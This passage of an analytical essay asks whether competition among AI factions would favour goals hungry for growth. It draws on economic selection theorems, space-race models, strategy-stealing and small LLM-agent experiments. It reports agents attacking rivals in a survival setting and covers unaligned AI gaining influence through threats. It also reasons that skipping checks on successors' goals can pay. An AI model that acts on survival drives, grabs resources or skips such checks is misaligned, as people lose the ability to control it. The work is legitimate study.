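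A faction may have other reasons to stop growing. Insurance is less valuable when resources regrow quickly. If a faction can double what it has left every year, it can recover from a 99% loss in about seven years, provided it can do without its yearly unit for a while and nobody prevents it from rebuilding. Growth can also be dangerous. Bostrom suggests that a single dominant AI might avoid some technologies if it isn't sure of its stability, because they could help a rebellion. Similarly, a small faction could refuse to grow if it fears losing control of its expanding parts.

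Most satiated factions with rivals would probably accumulate resources for defence, at least until they feel safe. This is a judgement about incentives, since nobody has observed such a faction.

### Who ends up with the wealth?

Ramsey conjectured that a society whose households differ in patience would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker gave a formal version in 1980. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved the conjecture in Ramsey's continuous-time setting, for a one-sector economy without borrowing. In their model, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

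The result follows from the Ramsey rule when the return falls as capital accumulates. A household adds to its capital only while the return is above its own ρ, so the return ends up equal to the ρ of the most patient household. Every other household has a higher ρ and consumes its capital. If three factions have a ρ of 1%, 2% and 5%, the return settles at 1% and the first faction ends up with all the capital, even though the second was only slightly less patient.

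The curvature η doesn't affect the long-run result, because when r equals ρ, the growth rate (r − ρ)/η is zero whatever η is. The most patient faction would end up with all the capital at any curvature the model allows. This helps a patient faction with a satiable goal. In the shared market described earlier, a faction that always reinvested half its income lost nearly all its share. A faction that follows the Ramsey rule would instead cut its consumption as the return fell. It would start to lose capital only if a rival pushed the return below the faction's own ρ, which a rival that never consumed anything could do.

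The outcome is less extreme if the return never falls. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that households then split into two classes, one whose wealth falls to zero or to subsistence level and one whose wealth grows without limit. More than one faction could then keep growing, though their shares would still diverge if they grew at different rates.

New arrivals can also change the result. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* studies an economy that people keep entering with no wealth, and finds that less patient people may hold capital permanently alongside the most patient. A likely reason is that population growth keeps capital scarce enough for the return to stay above several groups' ρ. If new AI systems kept appearing and had something to sell besides capital, the most patient faction might never own everything.

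### Mistaken beliefs and growing economies

Patience doesn't help a faction much if it keeps making bad investments. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing. The trader that saves at the highest rate eventually controls all the wealth, but only if it also divides its investments among possible outcomes according to their true probabilities. The Kelly rule for gamblers works on the same principle.

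Sandroni in 2000 and Blume and Easley in 2006 let traders choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, present the result as a survival index:

log β − belief error.

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader puts on next year's value compared with this year's, so log β is −ρ. The belief error measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, which in these models means its consumption falls towards zero.

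This puts impatience and error on the same scale. Suppose an event has a 50% chance each year and a faction puts it at 60%. The error is 0.02, which hurts the faction as much as two extra percentage points of time preference. Ten independent mistakes of that size every year would hurt it as much as 20 extra points. A faction that eventually learns the truth is safe from this because its errors shrink over time, but the harm from impatience continues. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) describes these markets as favouring the patient over the smart, since a faster learner still vanishes if it is less patient.

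Curvature doesn't appear in this index, because the theorem assumes that the total amount available for consumption stays within fixed bounds. When total consumption grows steadily at a rate G, Blume and Easley add (1 − η)G to the index. An equivalent and simpler way to rank traders is by

ρ + ηG + belief error,

where the lowest score wins. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise finds that only the investor with the lowest index survives, and his index depends on patience, accuracy of beliefs and curvature. As Dindo (2017), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, summarises Yan's result, the investor with the lowest curvature dominates a growing economy if all else is equal.

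The first two terms are the Ramsey rule again. For its consumption to grow at G, a faction must earn a return of ρ + ηG. So when beliefs are accurate, the faction that would accept the lowest return wins.

Suppose one faction has an η of 1 and a ρ of 2%, while another has an η of 2 and a ρ of 1%. If total consumption grows by 3% a year, they score 5% and 7%, and the first faction wins despite being less patient. At 1% growth they tie. If growth stops, the second faction wins, and if the economy shrinks, its advantage increases. So the selection argument is strongest when the economy keeps growing fast. At 50% growth a year, a faction with an η of 2 would need a ρ 50 percentage points lower to match an equally well-informed rival with an η of 1.

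Fast growth can't last forever, though. Going from using all the Earth's sunlight to using the sun's whole output takes about 30 doublings. Over that expansion, an η lower by 1 gives the same advantage as a ρ lower by one percentage point for about 2,100 years. Once growth stops, a lower η gives no further advantage, but the advantage from a lower ρ keeps adding up. An insatiable faction could therefore gain most of the resources during the expansion and later lose them to a more patient faction with a satiable goal, if the patient faction survived that long and trade continued.

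### Would these results hold for AI factions?

The theorems don't cover the two kinds of faction that feature most in the selection argument. Blume and Easley assume that more consumption is always better, which excludes a faction satisfied with one unit a year. They also assume that each extra unit adds less value than the one before, and that the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. These two assumptions exclude a paperclip maximiser whose value is proportional to resources. Its score as η approaches zero suggests that it would do well in a growing economy, but this is an extrapolation.

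They also assume complete markets, in which traders can buy or sell a claim on any event at any date. Traders can then sell whatever they would have consumed in futures they consider impossible. If only one trader has correct beliefs, only that trader still holds claims on the future that arrives. AI factions might trade in far more detail than people do, but some of the most important events would be hard to insure, such as one faction conquering all the others, because nobody would be left to pay the claims.

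When markets are incomplete, a mistaken faction can win. In Blume and Easley's example, traders who are too optimistic about an asset bid up its price. Better-informed traders sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less, and they vanish from the market because they save too little. Beker and Chattopadhyay found a related case in a market with only money and one risky asset, where a patient trader with correct beliefs disappears. An AI faction that overestimated the return on factories could outgrow a wiser rival in this way.

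Even complete markets don't guarantee the result. Dindo separates caution about risk from willingness to postpone consumption, while the simpler models describe both with the single number η. With the two separated, several traders can survive together, early luck can decide who wins, or the trader with the most accurate beliefs can vanish. Dindo's model fits an AI faction that hates gambles but is happy to wait better than the simpler models do.

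The least realistic assumption is probably that property is secure. In all these models a trader loses wealth only by consuming it, making a bad investment or accepting a bad deal, and nobody can seize it. That might be true of AI factions under a strong legal order, but it wouldn't be true of factions fighting for control of the solar system. In that kind of fight, the models would describe only the peaceful part of the contest.

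It is easier to judge whether growth continues. Rapid expansion would favour factions with low curvature, while patient factions would have the advantage once expansion ended. But the theorems concern the very long run, and something else may decide the contest before either advantage has much effect.

### Why evolution left people impatient

If patience is such an advantage, people have surprisingly little of it. Levine and colleagues review several biological explanations for this impatience. Rogers argued in 1994 that evolution should remove discounting from decisions that affect only the person making them. Others reached similar conclusions in different settings.

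Levine and colleagues point out that the risk of dying before tomorrow, a common explanation for impatience, explains impatient behaviour but not impatient preferences, since even a perfectly patient person would hurry if tomorrow were uncertain. The same would apply to AI factions. With an η of 1 and a ρ of 1%, a faction that expects a 20% chance of destruction every year will act as if its ρ were 21% and reinvest about 70% of its income instead of 98.6%. This assumes that the danger doesn't depend on the faction's size. If growing makes the faction safer, the same danger is a reason to reinvest more. Robson and Samuelson found that evolution can favour impatient preferences when risks to survival hit a whole population at once.

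*Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) summarises a model by Hansson and Stuart in which natural selection favours saving at the "golden rule" rate, the rate that gives every generation the highest consumption that can last. Developed Western countries save well below this rate, but it isn't the highest possible rate either. In the Solow model it equals α, or about one third of output. People turn consumption into children, so ancestors who saved everything would have left no descendants. An AI faction's consumption needn't produce any growth, so the biological limit on saving is a poor guide to what AI factions would do.

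Levine and colleagues offer an explanation that depends on conflict. In their model, farmers invest in crops and sheriffs demand a share, threatening to punish anyone who refuses. The punishment comes later than the payment, so an impatient farmer fears it less. A sheriff can see how patient each farmer is and demands less from the impatient ones. Impatient farmers also invest and produce less, so whether selection favors them depends on which effect is larger.

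The model's formulas show how this can favour impatience. If α, which here measures how strongly a farmer's output responds to investment, is one third, a farmer who gives the next period half the weight of the present earns about 12% less from farming than a perfectly patient farmer, but faces demands about 65% smaller. For some values of the model's other parameters, impatient farmers survive indefinitely alongside patient ones, while the sheriffs evolve towards perfect patience.

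The advantage depends on the sheriff knowing that the farmer is impatient. If AI factions could inspect one another's goals, they might meet this condition more easily than people do. A satiated faction could have a similar advantage, because a rival would gain little by threatening to destroy a surplus that the faction doesn't care about.

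## Could a faction grow first and consume later?

A patient faction can reinvest everything while it still has something to gain from growing, and consume afterwards. Until it starts consuming, it would behave much like a faction with insatiable goals. If most factions can and will do this, insatiable factions don't reinvest at a higher rate than their rivals, and the selection argument fails at its second premise.

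Much of the debate about this reply concerns a race to settle the universe. No AI system is close to being able to do that, but physics limits what the racers could do, so some of the claims can be checked.

### The race to the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread from star to star when nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems and whoever lands first gets the system. A colony gathers resources for a while, then launches seeds, craft that can each found another colony.

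Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive to found colonies of their own. Some of its descendants could leave earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and after enough generations everyone at the front would be descended from colonists like them. The front stops speeding up only when an average of one seed from each colony survives, because its colonies then have no spare seeds to trade for speed. Hanson makes the same point in *The Great Filter*, where he says that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered.

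He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind will hurry after the frontier if they keep their ancestors' goals, rather than settle down to enjoy what remains. This is the selection argument applied to speed instead of thrift. It requires that colonists have varied goals and the freedom to act on them, and that competition lasts for many generations.

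Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked Hanson in a 1998 email exchange whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave at least a 5% chance that similar assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

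### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, answered Hanson in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also expand at close to maximum speed and pursue welfare only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can.

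The Eudaimonians travel slightly slower because their probes carry extra information. Any self-copying probe needs an AI to guide it and a huge store of technical and astronomical data. Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to that store, which is a small part of a probe that also needs engines, fuel and factories. Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, a smaller difference than a stray meteorite or an awkward gap between stars would make.

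These figures are guesses, but the penalty could be a million times larger and still come to only 10,000 light-years, about a millionth of the distance covered.

The argument depends on the race ending. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a speed penalty of one part in a trillion would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround them and take nearly everything beyond. Shulman answers that the universe is expanding, so only a finite number of galaxies are close enough to reach, which limits the distance over which faster colonizers can pull ahead.

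The argument also needs the instructions to survive the journey. Living things accumulate mutations in every generation, but probes can compare several copies of their instructions and correct the errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer. (Goals might still drift in other ways as successors redesign themselves.)

Shulman doesn't expect the Eudaimonians to be frugal while they expand. If burning a star system gets their probes to many more systems before anyone else, burning it produces more happy lives in the end. As the reachable universe fills up, there is less to gain from speed, so they would burn less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

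Hanson accepted much of this in a comment. He agreed that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources if it competed as aggressively as everyone else and started using each system only once that system had fallen too far behind to affect the race. But he said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

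Hanson's 2008 chapter had already given another reason to think deferral could work. A colony can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to settlers who stay put. Competition at the frontier selects against this "only weakly", yet the settlers who stay determine who owns the region afterwards, because they can develop it and spread to the abandoned systems nearby. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed system can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If invasion took few resources, a faction that put off consumption could lose its savings to an invader.

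Shulman's argument shows that a faction can postpone using resources without losing the race. But the Eudaimonians' goal is insatiable, like the total utilitarian's, so the argument doesn't show that a faction with a satiable goal would enter the race at all. A faction content with one comfortable star system would need some other reason to expand, such as safety.

### How much speed can a faction buy?

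Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, checks how much of the universe a race like this would waste. He assumes a civilisation that can convert matter completely into energy. If it turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

√(1 − f²).

Burning half the mass gives 87% of the speed of light, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%, so the gains in speed shrink quickly. The extra speed might still decide a race, because the first to arrive takes everything and traveling at 99.995% instead of 99.5% saves about five million years over a billion light-years.

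Other limits apply before factions have burned much. At these speeds a grain of dust hits with the energy of a bomb, and the thin gas between the stars becomes damaging radiation. Heavier shielding helps, but every design has a speed it can't survive. Once all the factions have reached that limit, burning more doesn't make any of them faster.

The total resources needed are also small because a faction has to send only a few probes to each destination, where they can build whatever else they need. Sandberg estimates that a single solar system has enough mass to send more than five million kilograms of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. He concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with the space a civilisation could reach.

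He allows for two exceptions. If many probes die on the way, a faction may have to send huge numbers to be sure that one arrives. And once two rivals are both at the speed limit, each can keep improving its odds of winning by launching more probes. Either case could use up any amount of resources.

In Sandberg's calculations, if two factions start from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's launches, the one with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places at higher speed. This result doesn't depend on what either faction plans to do on arrival, so the calculations don't favour insatiable factions as such.

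A poorer group can sometimes win by waiting. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group spends 80% of a solar system's resources on a dash to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer rival that left immediately would take 361 years. If it first spent at most a few decades gathering resources from nearby stars, it could arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

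Hanson and Sandberg reach different conclusions partly because they assume trips of different lengths. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so faster strategies have many generations in which to spread. Sandberg's probes can cross to another galaxy in one trip, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. Nobody knows which kind of travel would be practical.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

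The idea of copying a hungrier rival also applies to markets, politics and ordinary economic growth. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world where humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share human goals, controls 1%. Humans would end up with at least 99% of the universe if, for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans had an analogous strategy that worked equally well.

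Strategy-stealing, a term from game theory, here means copying a rival's strategy, which requires no theft or spying. An aligned AI could run the same sort of business as the unaligned one and put the money into a different bank account. The humans gain "flexible influence", which they can use later for whatever they decide they want. This suits both a faction that is postponing consumption and one that hasn't settled on a goal.

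Christiano takes the argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to 1. Suppose 100 players have the same options and prospects, and 99 of them form a coalition against the last. If the coalition knows how its opponent chooses actions, each member can independently choose the same way. By symmetry, all 100 players expect the same share, so the coalition expects 99% of the total.

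The theorem's guarantee applies only to majorities. Taylor describes a game in which everyone who picks the most popular action shares the prize. The members of a majority coalition can all pick the same action, chosen at random from a very long list, and take nearly everything because outsiders will rarely guess it. So a faction with 10% of the resources has no guarantee of keeping 10%, however closely it copies its rivals. Taylor also warns that copying is hard to define outside a game. The best way to gather resources depends on where a faction is and what it has, so a rival's plan may not work for it.

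Christiano accepts that the assumption "isn't really true" but thinks it is close enough to act on, and discusses eleven ways it could fail. Readers on the forum page were less confident. The 23 who estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough gave answers from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%.

Most of the eleven failures have little to do with how much a faction wants. Christiano thinks the most important is that humans might be unable to build AI that shares their goals. Others arise because some goals are easier to teach to an AI, build institutions around, or persuade people to adopt.

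Appetite matters when a party wants something besides influence over the future. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend a tenth of theirs. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence (9% on those exact figures). Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and says the majority could even recover the lost influence, for instance by taxing savers.

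If an AI starts with 1% of all resources, how the humans consume determines whether it gains an advantage only once or keeps gaining. If they consume nine tenths of their resources at the start and let the remaining tenth grow as fast as the AI's, the AI's share of influence stays at about 9%. But if they consume nine tenths of their output every year, the AI's share keeps growing. In an economy where full reinvestment doubles resources yearly, the AI would hold half of all resources in just under eight years.

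Christiano suggested handling this problem by looking only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, so that someone who cares less about the future counts for less. In the comments, Wei Dai called this "too glib", because people might decide after reflection that they should have cared much more. By then, even a one-time loss could have cost them much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that the loss would happen only once, particularly if people's preferences are inconsistent over time. For example, someone who plans every year to start saving next year would keep falling behind.

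Christiano replied that he does worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it. He particularly feared that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. That would be worse than dropping out of the competition, because it would strengthen a rival.

After this exchange, the assumption is still fairly plausible for patient factions that know they are patient. It is much weaker for people, who would have to save for a future self whose wishes they can't yet predict.

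### Wanting growth for itself

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which rivals a faction could not copy. A utilitarian could copy a paperclip maximiser, because the maximiser wants resources in order to make something. The utilitarian can do all the same things until the end and then make happy minds instead of paperclips. Even if both want unlimited resources, neither has an advantage over the other.

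Locusts are different because they want expansion for its own sake and have no later use for what they gain. Carlsmith imagines them arriving in a new galaxy and burning it to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would usually think this was crazy, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

Suppose two factions, the locusts and a paperclip maximiser, each have a home galaxy, and 99 more lie ahead in a line. Burning a galaxy gets a faction to the next one 1% sooner, and the first to arrive keeps it. The locusts burn every galaxy they reach. If the maximiser leaves its home galaxy intact, it falls behind and ends up with only that galaxy. It can keep pace by burning every galaxy too, but then at best it has only the last one left to make paperclips from.

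Two paperclip maximisers in the same position would both prefer to burn less and divide the galaxies. Carlsmith thinks that better technology may make such agreements easier. An agreement to burn less has nothing to offer locusts, who like burning resources. (Whether rivals could restrain them by other means is a separate matter.)

A satiable faction might keep up with locusts in a race to expand more easily than a paperclip maximiser could. Every star the maximiser burns leaves it with less material for paperclips. A faction that needs only one star system can burn every other star in a galaxy and lose nothing it values. The satiable faction still needs a reason to race, but fear of the locusts might be enough. This follows from how the goals are defined, and nobody has tested it in a real contest.

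So whether a faction wants resources for some use or wants growth itself may matter more than whether its goals are satiable.

| What the faction wants | Appetite | Can it put off consumption? | When does it stop racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comfortable star system | Satiable | Yes | When it feels safe |
| As many paperclips as possible | Insatiable | Yes | When further racing would cost more paperclips than it gains |
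| Good lives for people alive now | Satiable | Only in part | When racing endangers those people more than it protects them |
| Growth itself | Insatiable | It has no consumption to put off | Never, while it can still grow |

How much the difference matters depends on whether burning more lets a faction expand faster, and on whether factions can seize what others have claimed. If Sandberg is right that everyone soon reaches the same top speed, the locusts gain very little by burning a whole galaxy. They would then have no decisive advantage over a paperclip maximiser in the race, though they might still try to take what it had claimed.

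Sandberg assumes that a faction couldn't gain resources by attacking their owner, because the owner can destroy them first and the invader would lose whatever it used in the attack. He makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. A locust faction that enjoys seeing resources burned, whoever burns them, could well be such an invader. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that defence will have the advantage in space. If it doesn't, peaceful factions would have to build large arsenals, and locusts would enjoy the arms race. A commenter on the transcript of the talk guesses that there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value on average.

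Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith describes milder differences that could also prevent copying. Some factions refuse to lie, steal or break promises, while their rivals don't. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that only some factions object to. A faction might have frail humans to protect, or might spend resources to ensure that its successors keep its goals, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. Factions that stop to think could lose to more reckless ones, even if the reckless ones are mistaken by their own standards. The commenter expects that a rush to launch probes would make this last problem worse.

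Few of these differences correlate with appetite. A total utilitarian has an unlimited appetite but may object strongly to a strategy that causes suffering, while an AI that only wants one car to be red has a tiny appetite and no scruples. If scruples and caution decide the contest, we can't predict the winner by comparing the factions' appetites.

### Goals that can't wait

A paperclip maximiser can easily put off consumption, since a paperclip made in a billion years serves its goal as well as one made today. Waiting is harder for a faction that wants the people who are alive now to live well, because those people will die in the meantime.

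Supporting them may directly use only a modest share of the faction's resources if their needs are fixed, but that share depends on the faction's size. When resources can double every year, supplying one unit a year requires setting aside 1.44 units at the start, as it did for the satiated faction earlier. A faction that starts with ten units will therefore end up with about 86% as much as a rival that starts with the same amount and consumes nothing. If both start with two units, it will end up with only about 28%.

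Slow growth makes the burden heavier. At a return of 5% a year, the faction has to set aside 20 units to provide the same yearly unit, so even a faction with 100 units ends up 20% behind. If the number of people or their standard of living grows in step with the faction's wealth, the gap never stops widening.

Protecting people could take more resources than feeding them. Christiano points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans depend on. Similar threats against the AI would work less well, although machines also have weak points, such as the complex infrastructure that keeps them running. A faction with people to protect may therefore have to put more resources into defence than its rival, or give in to threats.

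In an emergency, the faction could put people into cold storage and revive them after the contest. Christiano thinks this would be workable, though most people would be very unhappy if it were necessary, and he thinks it almost certainly won't be. For people who want to live their lives now, cold storage would mean giving up much of what the faction was supposed to protect.

A faction may also need certain people to survive because its goal is to do whatever they want. They have to be free to think and safe from manipulation so that they can decide what its resources are for. Christiano suggests they could avoid manipulation by speaking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but says cutting off contact with other humans would be a much greater sacrifice than physical isolation.

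Shulman's probes raise the same difficulty. They could carry instructions to obey later orders, so the people at home wouldn't need to choose a final goal before launch. But then a rival could persuade the people who send the orders instead of having to catch or outrun the probes.

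## Would natural selection push AI goals towards growth?

So far the factions have kept the goals they began with, and only their resource shares have changed. If their goals can also evolve, the factions might come to want growth even when none of them wanted it at the start.

This could defend the selection argument against the objection that a patient faction can grow first and consume later. That objection holds only if the faction still has its original goal when it is time to consume.

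### From Malthus to Moloch

In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that populations tend to grow until they run short of food. Charles Darwin saw that if the survivors of such a shortage differ from those who die, and pass the difference on to their young, the population changes over generations. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler extended Darwin's idea to machines, which he expected to rule the world one day. *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on AI and evolution by Boudry and Friederich, points out that many early predictions of this sort rested on the mistaken belief that evolution is a climb towards greater intelligence, when it only favours whatever leaves more descendants.

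Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applied the corrected idea to what people enjoy. Agents who spend some of their resources on things they enjoy lose in the long run to agents who spend everything on fitness. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) generalized the worry. If competition is fierce enough, competitors have to give up whatever they value that doesn't help them compete, even if they would all rather keep it.

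### What natural selection needs

Boudry and Friederich use the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 definition of natural selection, which has three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another, their offspring must resemble them, and the differences must affect how many offspring they leave. These conditions don't require genes, or even life, so AI factions could meet them if their appetites differed, if their successors inherited those appetites, and if factions with larger appetites left more successors.

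Populations can meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution fully or only marginally, a point Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. An empire is a marginal case. It may outgrow its neighbours because of better institutions, but it doesn't have offspring in any clear sense. An AI faction that grows by adding chips and factories is rather like an empire, and its growth is sorting. That growth becomes goal evolution only if the faction's parts or successors develop different goals.

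### Do AI systems differ in appetite?

No experiment has measured how satiable an AI faction's goals are, but a few have looked at how present language models behave when they can take more than they need. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would stop when they had enough. Each model ran each benchmark ten times, for 100 steps per run. In the simplest benchmark with a target, the model had to keep one quantity near a set level while random changes pushed it up and down, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. A harder version had two such quantities. At every step the model saw the current level of each quantity and the reward it had earned, which was lower if it overshot.

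Both models mostly succeeded with one target, but with two they often kept raising one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 287 units over by step 28. At step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and the additions kept growing, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 units at a time. By step 99 it was 10,984 units over. In another run, the same model spent several steps reducing an overshoot from 48 units to 31, then began adding 5 units a step again and finished 131 units over.

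In another benchmark, the models had ten units to divide between two goals at each step. Both goals had diminishing returns, so the best plan was to keep them in balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put all ten units into one goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the goals helped a good deal, though some runs still went wrong.

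*BioBlue* gives examples of these failures rather than rates, and some runs went well to the end. Most failures came after a period of success, which suggests that the models had understood the task. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post on the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, offers several explanations. A model might start imitating its own recent actions. Its training might have biased it towards maximising one thing, especially if the training simply added up the scores for separate goals, because an agent can then neglect one goal and make up the loss on another. Long repetition might also disturb a model's internal state, somewhat as boredom or stress affects people. The post leaves open whether the failures reflect a real tendency or just limited ability.

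Imitation seems the most likely explanation for the run that ended 10,984 units over. Adding five more units each time is a simple number sequence, and language models learn by continuing sequences. A model stuck in a sequence isn't insatiable in any useful sense. The model also earned less reward as it went, whereas an insatiable faction gets more of what it values by taking more.

The selection argument is also about investing, whereas the models were consuming. One *BioBlue* benchmark does involve a kind of investment, because food grows back if the model leaves enough of it. One model harvested so greedily that it slowed the regrowth. The other let the food build up to the maximum and then ate less than it could have. A faction that behaved like the greedy harvester would have a low reinvestment rate and fall behind its rivals.

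*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) had earlier found the same problem in a more extreme form. In its experiment, groups of language-model agents shared a fishery for up to twelve months. All seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, ruined the fishery in the first month. They gained a total of 20 out of a possible 120.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran an experiment closer to a contest between growing populations. They placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and finding a source gave the agent 50. An agent with 150 units to spare could create another agent, and one that ran out of energy died. The agents' instructions included these rules but no goal.

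When Masumori and Ikegami ran this with GPT-4o mini, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. They take this growth as a sign of a built-in drive to reproduce. But the instructions listed reproduction among a handful of possible actions, and the example of an agent's status report included a list of its descendants, so the agents may just have been following cues in the set-up.

Most of these agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units, while a substantial minority saved up more first. Selection can't use this apparent variation in thrift, because every agent ran on the same model with the same instructions, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no way for a thrifty parent to have thrifty offspring.

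They also compared different models, this time with the population limited to 60 agents. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring, even though they had enough energy and moving used twice as much as staying put. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a satiable model and an insatiable one. However, the GPT-4.1-mini agents had been trying hard to reproduce and settled only after the population reached its limit, so they may have stopped because they had no further use for their energy.

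The models differed most when energy was scarce. Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave some of its energy away in 83% of trials. Every percentage in these results is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials.

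The attacks also depended on wording. When the instructions included one extra sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests GPT-4o had a genuine survival instinct when it hadn't been told it was playing a game. It could equally mean that the model acts out whatever story it seems to be in. In either case, a single sentence shouldn't be able to remove a faction's settled goal.

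Agents didn't always put survival first. In a different test, they were told to collect treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time.

Running a business might be a better test of a model's appetite for growth than gathering energy on a grid. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which a model runs a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a kind of meltdown. These are failures of competence, and they don't show whether a model would keep trying to expand the business.

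So language models behave differently from one another when they could take more, which meets the first condition in a weak sense. This is weak evidence about how future factions would behave, because companies built these models to carry out tasks for people, newer models have since replaced them, and none of them had property or a lasting goal of its own. The Sugarscape-style agents could also remember only three steps back.

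### Would successors inherit the goal?

Goals are easy to copy accurately. Even in living cells, according to Boudry and Friederich, errors in copying DNA usually affect no more than one letter in ten billion per generation. Digital systems can do better, as Shulman said of space probes. If factions only copied themselves, new goals would almost never appear, and selection could only sort among the existing ones.

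A faction that only copied itself would never improve. To keep up with its rivals, it has to design better systems, and a new design might not have exactly the same goal as the old one. If a goal has a 99.9% chance of surviving each redesign, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests that AI systems could go through millions or even billions of generations in a human lifetime. To have a 50% chance of surviving a million redesigns, a goal would need about a 99.99993% chance of surviving each one.

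A faction can reduce the risk by testing each new design before trusting it with anything important. Testing takes time, though, and a less careful rival can use that time to grow.

Suppose testing slows a careful faction, so that its resources double every 1.1 years instead of every year. A careless rival of the same size skips the tests and, during each doubling, loses 5% of its resources to successors with other goals. If those successors grow at the same rate as the rival and leave everyone else alone, then after 30 years the rival and all its descendants have 6.6 times as much as the careful faction. Only 21% of this still serves the rival's original goal, but that is 1.4 times what the careful faction has, so skipping the tests served that goal better than testing would have. If the rival loses 10% per doubling instead, the resources still serving its original goal are only 0.28 times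 the careful faction's, and testing would have served it better.

A faction that doesn't mind what its successors want has no such trade-off, so it can skip the tests and count the whole 6.6 as a success. Countries that founded colonies they couldn't control are a loose parallel. Many of those colonies broke away, and some became very powerful. A country that had refused to found any colony it couldn't control would have had less influence.

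One problem for the selection argument is that selection may not favour the faction with the biggest appetite. A paperclip maximiser is as insatiable as a faction can be, but a successor that makes staples is worthless to it, so it has to test every new design carefully. A faction that just wants its descendants to do well, whatever they want, can expand more freely. Such a faction might want growth for its own sake, like the locusts, but it might equally resemble a fairly relaxed parent.

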